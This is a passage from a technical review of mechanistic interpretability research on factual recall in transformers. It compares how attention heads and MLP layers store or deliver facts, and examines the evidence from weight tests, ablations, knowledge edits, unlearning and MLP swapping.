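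### Does the account hold for newer models?

In newer models too, the processing needed at the subject's position is usually complete long before the model produces the answer. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each. They froze the subject's vectors after a given layer, so that all later layers read the same vectors, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen.

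The same handover occurs in a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right, and can attend in both directions. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), restoring the subject's vectors brought back most of the answer through roughly layer 24, while restoring the vector at the masked position did almost nothing. This reversed between about layers 25 and 28.

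The idea that the model finishes enriching the subject before other positions read it is less well supported. Hochman and colleagues gave the later layers the finished vector for the right subject but took the earlier layers' vectors from a prompt about someone else. Llama then failed on 44.5% of prompts and Qwen on 56.1%. In those cases, the answer also depended on information that other positions had read from the subject in the earlier layers.

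They also searched for the smallest set of layers that had to process the subject. They passed its vector through only some of the layers and filled in the skipped ones from a prompt about another person. The sets averaged about 6 layers in Llama and 8 in Qwen, counting the embedding as a layer, and some had gaps between layers. In about 80% of cases, they found an alternative set that also worked, usually with more and later layers. It is unclear whether the models use these alternatives in normal runs. The results count against the view that a fact sits in one particular MLP layer, but they don't distinguish the role of MLPs from that of attention, because each step removed a whole layer.

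*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, a study of 17 models, tried to make that separation for the enrichment stage and got conflicting results for Qwen. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, restoring the outputs of early attention layers at the subject's last token brought back much of the answer. But when the whole vector was restored, corrupting only the attention layers that seemed most important reduced the recovery by just 8%, while corrupting the corresponding MLP layers reduced it by 84%. Setting the outputs of five neighbouring attention layers to zero, however, substantially lowered the subject's attributes rate.

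The paper gives the last test the most weight, because information can bypass a single disrupted attention layer, and concludes that these models store many facts in early attention. The athlete study suggests another explanation, that early attention gathers the parts of a name. Removing it would then lower the attributes rate even if MLP layers stored every fact. The tests therefore show that Qwen depends on early attention, but not that early attention stores the facts. The difference doesn't follow model families neatly either, since Llama-3.2-3B also lost more when the researchers removed early attention.

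Some of the lookup may also happen at the last position. In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen-2.5-3B questions such as which continent Kenya is in. They took the difference between the vectors for two countries at the end of the question and removed, as far as they could measure, the part that encoded the continents. The remainder mainly indicated which country the question was about. They then reversed this component in a single layer, leaving the vector at the country's name in that layer unchanged.

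In some layers, the reversal changed both the answer and the continent information that later layers built up. If heads had just copied an already computed "Africa" from the position of "Kenya", changing the country signal at the end of the question should have had little effect. Later layers seem to use this signal to retrieve or assemble the answer, although the experiment doesn't identify the weights involved. Wei and colleagues measured continents along only two dimensions, so some continent information may have remained in the component they reversed. The pattern also varied in a related test that named two countries. In Gemma, the country signal and the answer's content partly overlapped in the middle layers, while in Llama the country signal had no sustained effect.

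Some models that answer questions about images lack the early stage of recall for images. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found two sites of activity in every language model it tested, one in early layers at the subject's tokens and one in middle to late layers at the last position. In LLaVA-style models, which are existing language models trained further to accept images, only the late site was active when an image showed the subject. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both sites for images as well as text. According to the paper, the difference arises because the LLaVA-style models can't use their early MLP layers to look up facts about what an image shows, even though the language models they are built on do this for names in text.

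## Heads whose own weights hold part of the fact

In the athlete study, MLP layers looked up the sport and head 16.20 only converted it into a word. Other heads seem to do part of the lookup. In several models, researchers have found heads whose OV matrices map a country to its capital, in some cases before any other layer has processed the country.

### Testing a head without running the model

An OV matrix doesn't change after training, so a researcher can feed it any vector and see what it produces. The usual weight test multiplies the embedding e(s) of a source token s by the matrix and scores the result against every token t in the vocabulary:

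M(s, t) = e(s) · W_OV · u_t

Here u_t is the column of the unembedding matrix for token t. The result simulates a head that gives all its attention to an unprocessed token. In the row for "France", the head copies if "France" has the highest score, and maps a country to its capital if "Paris" does. Wang and colleagues' copy score for name movers is a version of this test that uses a slightly processed name vector.

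Testing the head on the bare embedding of "France" mostly rules out that it copied "Paris" from the source vector, because no MLP layer has added the capital yet. But the test ignores the QK matrix, so it doesn't show whether the head ever attends to "France".

### Associations in the heads of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J

Geva and colleagues had reason to suspect that heads store facts because the answer rose from an average of about 1,000th place in the subject's vector to first in the attention layer's output. But 1,000th place is in the top 2% of the vocabulary, so earlier layers may have already raised its rank considerably. A few poor rankings can also dominate an average. If the answer ranks 10th on nine prompts and 10,000th on a tenth, the average is 1,009.

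The researchers therefore applied the weight test to every case in which an attention layer's top token was the model's answer. They counted a fact as encoded in a head if the answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens for any token in the subject's name. At least one head met this condition in 30.2% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, the matches involved 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45 of 48.

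Seven heads in GPT-2 XL, which Geva and colleagues call "knowledge hubs", each extracted the answer for at least 10% of the prompts. The strongest entries in their matrices include hundreds of associations. Head 36.20 links "Norwegian" to "Oslo" and "Korean" to "Seoul", but also links "Vietnamese" to "Thai".

Many of the entries are loose associations rather than facts. Head 31.9 links "Sven" to "Swedish", "Norwegian" and "Danish". For Philippus van Limborch, head 44.16 gets "Amsterdam" from the token "van", along with "Dutch", "Holland" and "Vanessa". The matrix would give the same list for anyone with "van" in their name, so it encodes a general association with Dutch names, not information about van Limborch. For the "iPod" in "iPod Classic", head 37.3 lists "Macintosh", "iPod" and "Mac" along with the correct answer, "Apple".

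The 30.2% could therefore be too high as a measure of stored facts. It could also be too low, because heads normally read a subject's vector after earlier layers have enriched it, and an OV matrix may respond to information that the bare embedding lacks. Geva and colleagues describe the test as an approximation.

### Two heads that help to name a capital

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, found that GPT-2 small uses both a mapping head and a copying head to answer the same question. They gave the model 225 prompts, such as "As we all know, the capital of France is", made from 15 templates and 15 countries. Path patching showed that heads 9.8 and 10.0 had the largest positive direct effects on the answer. Head 10.0 is also one of the three name movers in the IOI circuit.

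Heads 9.8 and 10.0 both attend mainly to the country and write its name at the final position. The more attention they give the country, the further their output points towards its name, with correlations of 0.77 for head 9.8 and 0.90 for head 10.0.

The weight test distinguishes head 9.8 from head 10.0. When the researchers multiplied the country's vector at layer 9 by the OV matrix of head 9.8, correct capitals appeared among the top five tokens, and some still appeared when they used the country's bare embedding instead. Head 10.0 has no such mapping from countries to capitals. It is active in many tasks, including ones that depend only on the prompt, whereas head 9.8 is active mainly when the prompt concerns countries.

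Even after head 9.8 and the rest of layer 9, the country's name is still more probable than the capital's. The capital's name overtakes it only after the MLP layer in layer 10. Lv and colleagues compare this to a function call in which the heads pass "France" as an argument and the MLP layer applies most of a function that returns the capital.

To see how the MLP layer does this, they approximated its output by a sum:

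MLP output ≈ b + Σ_h w_h · a_h + w_r · r

Here a_h is the output of head h in the same layer, r is the residual stream that enters the layer, and w_h and w_r are fitted numbers. The vector b is the part of the MLP layer's output that isn't a rescaled version of its inputs. Within the plane defined by the unembedding vectors for a country and its capital, b points close to the direction from the country to the capital (cosine similarity 0.946). Adding b moves the prediction from "France" towards "Paris".

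But this formula is evidence against the idea that the MLP layer looks up each capital. The layer's fitted vector b is the same for every country, so it can favour capitals over countries but can't pick Paris for France and Rome for Italy. The other terms only rescale what is already there. When the researchers replaced every layer's MLP output with these approximations, the right capital's average logit barely changed (13.08 in one version and 13.15 in the other).

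If the approximation is accurate, the link between France and Paris was already in the residual stream before layer 10's MLP acted. Head 9.8 and the country's enriched vector are both likely sources of that link. The evidence is limited because the test covers only 15 countries and an average logit can hide errors for some of them.

### Scoring every head for a relation

In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) extended the weight test to every head in six models. Their method, MAPS, starts with a list of token pairs that express a relation, such as France and Paris or Egypt and Cairo. A head's score is the share of pairs for which the second token is among the k highest-scoring tokens in the first token's row. For most models, k is 1 for copying and 10 for other relations. They count a head as implementing the relation if it scores at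 least 15%.

In GPT-2 small, MAPS identified the three name movers and 21 other heads that can copy names. Six of the 21 were backup name movers that Wang and colleagues had already found. The other 15 show that a circuit for one task can leave out many heads with the same ability.

These scores describe what a head would write if it attended to a name. Head 8.11 scores 0.88 for name copying. On the prompt "This is a document about" followed by a name, it copied the name only 23% of the time, but after examples in which each name appeared twice in a row, it did so 92% of the time. Its weights did not change, so the prompt must have changed where it attended or what it read.

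One head can also score highly for several relations. In GPT-2 medium, MAPS found all the heads that Merullo and colleagues had linked to naming capitals, and 15 more. Many of the mover heads that copy names in the IOI task also qualified as country-to-capital heads.

Elhelo and Geva then tested whether models need these heads. They ranked heads by their country-to-capital score and set the outputs of the highest-ranked ones to zero at the last position of prompts such as "The capital of France is". They compared this with removing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

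| Model | Name-copying heads | Country-to-capital heads | Best country-to-capital score | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 71 | 60 | 0.98 | 38 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 27 | 26 | 0.97 | 45 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Pythia 12B | 23 | 31 | 0.97 | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 3 | 5 | 0.49 | 19 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
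| Llama-3.1 70B | 14 | 26 | 0.87 | 118 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.85 |

The damage was specific to the relation. In Pythia 12B, accuracy on two other tasks stayed at about 0.9 after the researchers removed the 75 capital heads. But other relations gave weaker results in the largest model, Llama-3.1 70B, where removing 133 country-to-language heads lowered accuracy on languages only from 0.96 to 0.90.

Like any ablation, the removal test can't show whether a head stores capitals or merely carries them. The evidence for storage is the heads' scores. In every model except Llama-3.1 70B, however, the researchers first passed the embeddings through the model's first MLP layer, so the link between France and Paris could be partly in that layer. In Llama-3.1 70B, they got better results without this step, and 26 heads still qualified, which is stronger evidence that the heads themselves contribute the link.

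### Heads that write something other than the word they attend to

A prompt can make a head attend to one word and write another even if it is not a mapping head. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) studies retrieval heads, which bring information from a long text to the point where the model answers. Wu and colleagues had earlier used a method that looks for heads that attend most to the token the model then produces. With that method, the highest score was 0.97 on a task that requires literal copying, but 0.03 on NoLiMa, a benchmark in which the question and the relevant sentence use different words.

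Gema and colleagues instead score what a head writes. Like Chughtai and colleagues, they split a head's direct credit for the answer by source position, but they leave out the normalisation step. They add up the credit from the relevant sentence and subtract the average credit for an equally long stretch of the remaining text. In an example with illustrative numbers, a head puts only 0.08 of its attention on "Kiasma", the name of a museum in Helsinki, but this adds 1.3 to the logit of the right answer, "Yuki".

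The researchers disabled the 50 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B. Its score on NoLiMa, which measures overlap with the right answer on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling the 50 heads chosen by the best of the older methods lowered it only to 0.292. Without the 50 highest-scoring heads, the model could still do arithmetic and answer questions such as which country Paris is in, so these heads are largely separate from the ones it needs to recall facts from its weights.

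The OV matrix can't contain the link between Kiasma and Yuki. The benchmark uses three different characters for each entry, and a fixed matrix can't turn the same museum into a different person each time. Earlier layers must have brought information about Yuki to the position of "Kiasma", where the head read it. If a head instead attends to "Paris" and writes "France", its own weights may supply the link. A head can score equally high in both cases.

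The researchers disabled the heads by replacing each head's query with an average one, so that the head no longer chose where to attend according to the content. They left its OV matrix unchanged. The drop to zero therefore shows that the model needs these heads to read from the right places, but it, too, leaves open whether their OV matrices transform what they read.

A control that scored heads only by their attention gives some indirect evidence about the OV matrices. Disabling the heads it chose did less damage in three of the six models, about as much in two, and more in Gemma-3-27B when the researchers disabled 20 or 50 heads. Considering what a head writes therefore helps identify important heads in some models, but attention alone can do as well or better in others.

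### Where theory allows facts to be stored

In principle, attention weights can store facts as well as MLP weights can. Using the associative memories that Bietti and colleagues describe, a head could store capitals as

W_OV = Σ_s e(s)ᵀ · u(capital of s)

with one term for each country s, so that multiplying "France" by this matrix returns approximately "Paris".

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Nichani and colleagues that a one-layer transformer with fixed random embeddings can store R facts about each of N subjects in either its attention weights or its MLP weights. In the proof, the number of weights needed grows roughly in proportion to N · R.

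Ravfogel and colleagues prove that embeddings can also store the facts. In their construction, each subject's embedding has one block for each of R relations. The vector for France might have one block that encodes "Paris" and another that encodes "French". The rest of the model only has to select the right block. Either a small MLP or R attention heads without an MLP can do this. Without the MLP, each head has 6 log N dimensions and each embedding has 6R log N + 6 log R + 1.

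A model built this way would answer every question correctly using attention alone, and the head for capitals would get direct credit for "Paris". But the embedding table would store the facts, and that head's weights would hold only a rule for reading one block, with nothing about France.

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained small transformers on invented facts and found that their MLPs had learned to select in this way. When they froze a trained MLP and gave the subjects new embeddings that encoded a different set of facts, the model answered questions about the new facts. This experiment tested selection by an MLP, and the version with attention heads remains a theoretical construction. The researchers suggest that in large language models, vectors with this structure may form in the middle layers, especially for names that span several tokens.

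In another experiment, trained models divided the work differently between attention and the MLP. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained transformers with one attention layer and an MLP on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each. The sequences had no pattern to exploit, so the models had to memorise them. Halfway through training, the researchers replaced all the sequences with new ones, and by the end the models had forgotten the first set. When they restored the old MLP weights but kept the new attention weights, recall of the first set rose above chance.

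The attention layer seems to have learned a general way of telling sequences apart. Nguyen and colleagues showed the model 1,000 sequences it had never seen and trained a simple classifier to identify each one from the activations. The classifier was soon right more than 80% of the time using the attention layer's output, but stayed well below 50% using the MLP's. They conclude that attention conveys which sequence the model is reading and the MLP stores how it continues.

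The task favours this result. It has only two tokens, 0 and 1, so a table of single tokens could not distinguish 100,000 sequences. The model has to recognise a combination of many bits, and a nonlinear MLP is well suited to that. In contrast, a single embedding identifies France, so an OV matrix can act on it directly. Facts about Michael Jordan are more like the bit sequences, because the model must combine two common names before it can look anything up. We might therefore expect heads to store facts mainly about subjects that one token identifies or that earlier layers have assembled into one vector. No one has tested this prediction across a large set of facts.

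### Telling copying, selecting and mapping apart

A head that attends to "France" could write "Paris" in three ways. The table shows what would happen in each case if an experimenter added an invented country, Zubrovia, whose vector has the same format as a real country's and encodes Lutz as its capital.

| What the OV matrix does | How "Paris" gets into the output | Output for Zubrovia |
|---|---|---|
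| Copies | Earlier layers already wrote "Paris" in a form ready for output | Zubrovia, and Lutz if it is in the same form |
| Selects | The matrix extracts the part of the vector that encodes the capital | Lutz |
| Maps | The matrix has an entry that links France to Paris | No reliable answer |

Only the mapping head stores the fact. Real heads can combine these operations, as head 9.8 does when it writes both the country and the capital.

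The weight test can misclassify a copying head as a mapping head, because words with related meanings often have similar embeddings. Suppose that the vectors for "France" and "Paris" each have length 1 and a dot product of 0.4, that most other words are further from both, and that the model embeds and unembeds words with the same vectors. Given "France", a copying head that multiplies every vector by 5 produces a score of 5 for "France" and 2 for "Paris". A mapping head that turns "France" into five times the vector for "Paris" produces a score of 2 for "France" and 5 for "Paris". "Paris" is probably among the top ten tokens for both heads, so MAPS could count both as country-to-capital heads.

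Elhelo and Geva considered whether similar embeddings might explain their results. They applied MAPS to random matrices with the same average and spread as the real ones. In five of the models, no random matrix qualified for any relation, and in GPT-2 XL only 5 did, compared with 250 real heads. This rules out chance matches but not the effect of similar embeddings, because a random matrix scrambles the similarities between words that a copying head preserves. A matrix that multiplies everything by the same number would be a better comparison. Researchers could also check whether "Paris" scores higher than "France" in the row for "France", not only whether it is in the top ten.

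Telling selecting from mapping is harder. The weight test assumes that a bare embedding contains only the word's identity. If the embedding of "France" already encodes "Paris", as in the construction by Ravfogel and colleagues, a head that only selects would get a perfect score. Counting parameters doesn't help with so few countries. Each head in GPT-2 XL has 64 dimensions, enough to store separate entries for all 43 countries in the test set, so a high score could come from either a list or a rule.

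Changing the facts in the source vector while keeping the head's weights fixed, as Ravfogel and colleagues did with their MLP, can show whether the head selects a fact already in the vector or uses its own weights to map the vector to the fact. The head is selecting if its output follows the new facts, and mapping if it keeps producing the old ones.

Elhelo and Geva report related evidence from countries whose names take several tokens. These countries have no single embedding, so a head normally reads a vector that earlier layers have assembled. In Pythia 12B, the scores calculated from one-token countries still predicted how often each head wrote the right capital for the longer names, with a correlation of 0.87. The head could be selecting the capital from the assembled vector, or it could have learned separate entries for both groups of countries during training.

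The test can also miss heads that do store facts, so a low score doesn't show that a head's weights hold none. An OV matrix might respond only to a country's enriched vector, or write the capital in a form that a later layer has to convert into a word. A direct reading was misleading for the MLP in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. When Lv and colleagues projected its output onto the vocabulary, the country and the capital both had a probability of about zero, even though adding that output made the capital overtake the country. MAPS also found few recognisable relations in early layers, perhaps because those layers don't yet write in the vocabulary's coordinates.

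## Editing and swapping components to find where a fact is stored

The weight test can't always show whether a head's own weights supply a fact. Researchers can also change a component's weights and ask the model about the fact again.

If a component stores the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball, changing its weights to link him to golf should change the answer to any question that depends on his sport. If the component only delivers the sport, the fact remains elsewhere in the model, and a question answered through other components should still get the old answer. For example, head 16.20 from the athlete study only converts the sport into a word. An experimenter could edit this head so that the model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "golf". But in a multiple-choice question, the right token might be "C", and other heads that may help produce it could still read the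 original sport from the vector at Jordan's name.

A single edit is weak evidence of where a fact is stored. If it fails on new questions, the only reason may be that it was trained on one wording. A fair comparison requires making the same change in different parts of the model and checking which edits carry over to other questions.

### Editing the MLP layers that look facts up

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. It uses a set of 1,567 athletes, each of whom plays one of three sports, and CounterFact, a collection of varied facts, each paired with a false alternative.

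They first selected weights by their effect on the output, using causal tracing and attribution patching, a faster, gradient-based version of activation patching. They compared these selections with the MLP layers that seem to look up the facts. To find these layers for the athletes, they trained probes (simple classifiers) to read the sport from the activations after each layer. They chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose steeply, which were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models.

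Facts in CounterFact have too many different answers for such probes, so the researchers used path patching twice. They first identified the heads and MLP layers that had a large direct effect on the logit difference, which they called the extraction mechanism. They then looked for MLP layers that affected the answer through this mechanism. Their method therefore follows the two-stage account of recall and can find layers that a measure of direct effects would miss.

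Guo and colleagues then trained only the selected weights so that the model would give a new answer. They also trained these weights on other facts and on ordinary text to limit side effects. The lookup, output-based and random selections all contained the same number of weights.

In the most informative test, each of 16 or 64 athletes was assigned a wrong sport. All selections of components did about equally well on the wording used in training, but only the lookup edits carried over well to multiple-choice questions. On those questions, the lookup edits beat the other selections by more than 40% in how often the model chose the new sport.

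The researchers retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Knowing one athlete's sport doesn't help predict another's, so a model that recovers the other half probably still had those facts in its weights. After edits guided by causal tracing, the models recovered up to 63% of the facts, compared with about 20% after lookup edits. Some of the 63% may come from guessing, since a random guess among three sports is right a third of the time. Editing all the weights, or all the MLP layers, gave results close to those of the lookup edits.

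Probing results were similar. After edits guided by causal tracing, probes could read the original sport from some early layers with almost 100% accuracy. The original sport was least detectable after lookup edits. Part of this difference comes from the edits' locations, because changing a late layer can't affect the activations in earlier ones. But the results confirm that the old sport was still available for other components to read.

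In another test, the researchers tried to make a model forget that basketball players play basketball. The table shows how often the model still gave the right sport, so lower numbers in the two middle columns mean more forgetting.

| Weights trained | Original wording | Multiple choice | Other athletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLP layers | 0.002 | 0.110 | 0.995 |
| All weights | 0.000 | 0.196 | 0.985 |
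| All MLP layers | 0.000 | 0.279 | 0.994 |
| Attribution patching selection | 0.000 | 0.767 | 1.000 |
| Random selection | 0.952 | 0.822 | 0.980 |
| Causal tracing selection | 0.201 | 0.849 | 0.998 |

The multiple-choice questions had four options, so guessing would score 0.25. The three selections that included all the lookup layers scored near or below that, while the others left most of the knowledge accessible. Editing the lookup layers therefore seems to matter more than avoiding everything else.

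Every athlete in this test plays basketball, so a model could score well by never choosing basketball. Its accuracy on other athletes wouldn't reveal this. The test with individually assigned sports doesn't have this problem.

Guo and colleagues also tried setting weights to zero instead of retraining them. Zeroing relatively few weights in the output-based selections stopped the model from giving the right sport in the original wording, but the model could still pick the right sport in multiple-choice questions. We would expect this if those selections contained a bottleneck on one route to the answer.

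### Which components the output-based methods selected

To find out why the output-based edits were fragile, Guo and colleagues measured how much of each mechanism the selections covered in edits to 16 CounterFact facts.

| Selection method | Share of extraction heads | Share of extraction MLPs | Share of lookup MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 50% | 60% | 9.1% |
| Causal tracing | 30% | 30% | 36.4% |
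| Lookup | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Attribution patching clearly favoured extraction, but causal tracing covered a slightly larger share of the lookup layers than of the extraction components. When Guo and colleagues trained masks to remove about 6 million weights, the causal tracing mask removed 0.15% of the extraction MLPs' weights, 0.13% of the lookup MLPs' weights and 0.11% of the extraction heads' weights. They conclude that output-based methods target extraction, but these differences are too small to support that conclusion for causal tracing on CounterFact.

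The lookup edits also did best on CounterFact's multiple-choice questions. Relearning didn't distinguish between the methods on CounterFact, because no edited model recovered more than 7% of the facts.

Guo and colleagues found that some attention heads after layer 2 affected how well a probe could read the sport. They left these heads out of the components they selected for fact lookup because earlier work had assigned that role to MLPs, and they never edited heads alone. Their results are good evidence that early MLP layers supply much of the model's information about athletes, but they don't rule out that some heads store part of it.

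### Why a successful edit doesn't locate a fact

Nearly every edit by Guo and colleagues worked when tested with the original wording, regardless of where in the model they made it. Hase and colleagues had already shown that such success is weak evidence of where a fact is stored. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, they used causal tracing to estimate how much information the MLP outputs around each layer carried about the answer. They then edited the fact at one layer at a time.

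Their main editing method was ROME, which adds a simple update to the second matrix of one MLP layer so that the subject's vector produces a new answer. They measured success with a rewrite score:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability of the new, false answer. If an edit raises it from 0.02 to 0.98, the score is 0.96 / 0.98, or about 0.98.

A larger tracing effect at a layer generally did not predict a higher rewrite score there, though it should have if tracing finds where a fact is stored and editing works best in that place. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative, at −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

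Part of the reason may be that there was little variation to explain, since ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But the result also held with three other editing methods and with other tasks, such as erasing a fact or making the model more confident in it. Across all these combinations, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest that editing one layer can override information that other layers have built up. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If editing layer 5, 13 or 21 alone can make the model give the same false answer, the edit's success at layer 13 doesn't show that layer 13 stored the true answer.

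These results are compatible with those of Guo and colleagues, who also found causal tracing a poor guide to where to edit. Hase and colleagues mainly measured whether the new answer appeared. They got similar results with paraphrased prompts, but those prompts kept the subject's exact name and still asked the model to complete a sentence. Guo and colleagues looked for the old answer in other ways, which is a harder test of whether an edit has removed it.

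Edits to heads can be just as misleading. Wang and Veitch tested an earlier claim that 16 of the 1,024 heads in Alpaca-7B encode truthfulness (*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, 2025). The earlier method chose the heads whose outputs best separated true answers from false ones, then added a fixed vector to each head's output. This improved the model's answers much more than doing the same to random heads. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best edit for each set of heads, 16 random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones.

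Wang and Veitch then tried editing 24 random heads one at a time. For five of them, editing that head alone improved the answers about as much as training across all the heads, though none of the five had stood out in the original search. Truthfulness is a general tendency rather than a stored fact, but the same reasoning applies to facts. Editing a head can change an answer because later components respond to its output, even if the head's weights played no special role before the edit.

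The problem extends to removing knowledge. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran controlled tests of methods that change only selected weights. According to Boglioni and colleagues, whose own experiment is described below, the tests showed no causal link between targeting those weights and successful forgetting.

### Heads that deliver an edited fact

Researchers can also use edits to check attribution methods, because they know which weights they changed. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) compared the contributions of attention and MLP layers before and after successful edits in GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B. The edits included ones made with ROME and with MEMIT, a related method that spreads its changes over several MLP layers.

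Although ROME and MEMIT change only MLP weights, the models' middle and later attention layers accounted for most of the increased support for the new answer. MLP layers added very little support in GPT-2 XL and a modest amount in Llama-2-7B. Anyone who used these contributions to locate the new fact would pick attention layers whose weights the edit had not changed.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *One Mask to Rule Them All*. An edit might make a model answer "krypton" instead of "radium" when asked what Marie Curie discovered. In GPT-2 XL, ROME edits raised the edited layer's average contribution to the new answer from 0.13 to 4.55, and the contributions of later attention layers then rose sharply. Later MLP layers behaved much as they did for the original facts.

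Holmov and colleagues call this overattention and argue that edits work by diverting attention to the new signal. Their measurements show that attention layers write more of the new answer, but this could happen even if the heads attend to the same places as before. If the edit puts a much stronger "krypton" signal into the source vector, a head writes more "krypton" with the same attention weight.

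They also tested whether the old facts survived. They trained a single mask on 3,000 edits to remove a small share of the edited layer's weights, then applied it to 1,700 new edits. For ROME in GPT-2 XL, removing 10% of the weights made the original answer more probable than the new one in 82% of the new edits. Across three models and both editing methods, the figure ranged from 68% to 82%. Keeping the mask in place during ROME editing lowered the edits' success rate from 98% to 38%.

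The edits therefore mostly suppress old facts without erasing them. But the recovery doesn't show that the old facts were stored in other layers, because ROME adds its update to a matrix that still contains the original weights. An old fact in that matrix could reappear once the mask disables the update.

*Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) argues that editors should change attention weights as well as MLPs. In its causal tracing of Qwen2.5-7B, attention contributed most to recall in the first five layers. As with other Qwen models, this could mean that early heads store facts or that they only gather the parts of a name. Editing only those heads and then asking the question in other formats would be a better test.

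### Facts planted in known weights

Researchers studying an ordinary model have no independent record of where it stores a fact. If they score one attribution method against a location defined by another, they learn only whether the two methods agree. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) avoided this circularity by choosing the location before training.

They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on text about 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change any weight. The researchers then tried to make the models forget three of the groups.

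They scored each forgetting method by how well its changes distinguished the weights that held those groups from all other weights, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the smaller model, the best existing method scored only 0.515 on email addresses, even though it greatly reduced how often the model produced them. A simple method given the weights to change scored 0.915.

Boglioni and colleagues tested whether the forgotten addresses could return by training the models on questions about different people, then prompting them up to 200 times for each forgotten address. The models leaked the fewest addresses after unlearning with the method that was given the location of the facts. This supports the reasoning behind the relearning test, because the experimenters knew where the facts were.

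But resistance to relearning doesn't prove that an edit hit the right weights. For phone numbers and driver's licences, edits made with the best existing method resisted relearning as well as edits made with the location given. The existing methods' location scores were low, but they might do better in ordinary models. The researchers scattered each group's facts at random among individual weights, whereas ordinary training might concentrate facts in certain layers.

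### Swapping a whole MLP

Another approach is to replace the component that is supposed to hold the facts. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* does this with one-layer transformers and random pairs of keys and values. A prompt contains one key among meaningless tokens, and the model has to produce the matching value at the end. The test has three steps:

1. The researchers build an MLP that stores one set of facts, freeze its weights and put it into a transformer.
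2. They train the rest of the transformer to answer the prompts.
3. They replace the MLP with one that stores different facts, without any further training, and ask the questions again.

Fact-adaptive accuracy is the share of answers that match the new MLP's facts. If the first MLP links key A to B and the second links A to C, a model that relies on its MLP will answer C after the swap, but a model whose attention weights have memorised the first set may still answer B. The best transformers in the study reached more than 99%, so their answers came almost entirely from the MLP.

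The design made this outcome likely. To get the transformers to use the inserted MLPs, the researchers removed the residual connections and fixed the attention layer's value and output matrices to the identity matrix. The OV matrix therefore copied its input unchanged and couldn't turn a key into a value. Attention could learn where to read, but the MLP had to supply the answer. The experiment shows that a transformer can divide the work this way, but it doesn't show that ordinary training leads to this division.

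A low score could also mean that the model fails to use facts that its MLP stores. In the study, usability is the fact-adaptive accuracy divided by the share of facts that the MLP stores. If an MLP stores 90% of the facts and the transformer answers 72% correctly after the swap, the MLP's usability is 0.8. MLPs that could hold more facts tended to be less usable.

*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Attention delivers an imprecise key to the MLP, and the error grows with the number of distracting tokens. If the right value scores only slightly higher than the others when the MLP receives the exact key, a slightly wrong key can change the answer. One could distinguish this failure from memorisation in attention by counting how many wrong answers match the old facts.

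Both studies also used swapping to edit facts about books and their authors in a one-layer language model. Garcia and colleagues changed 10% of the facts by swapping in a new MLP. Their score combines whether the model gives the new answers, whether it still gives them when the prompt is reworded, and whether other facts stay the same. Swapping scored 0.999 out of 1, compared with 0.550 for AlphaEdit, the best of the older editing methods they tested. Perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts the next token, rose by only 2% on other text.

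It is unclear how far this carries over to large language models. Garcia and colleagues leave pretrained models and models with several layers to future work. In Llama and Qwen, Hochman and colleagues found that recalling a fact typically took several layers, so there may be no single MLP to replace. Swapping a layer would also disrupt its other functions. Even in small models, where a fact is stored depends on the model's design. When Ravfogel and colleagues kept the MLP and replaced the subjects' embeddings, the model's answers changed to match the new embeddings.

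Researchers could test heads with a similar swap. They could train two copies of a pretrained model on different invented facts, exchange only the OV matrices, and count how many answers match each set of facts. If each model's answers switched to the other copy's facts, the heads would hold at least part of the new facts. The copies would have to remain similar enough for each to use the output of the other's heads.

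## Tracing credit from the head back to its sources

Researchers can also look for the source of an answer without changing any weights, by tracing credit backward through a single run. Direct logit attribution covers only the first step, from the logit to the components that write at the final position. Other methods continue from each of those components to the ones that supplied its inputs.

### How UNPACK divides a head's credit

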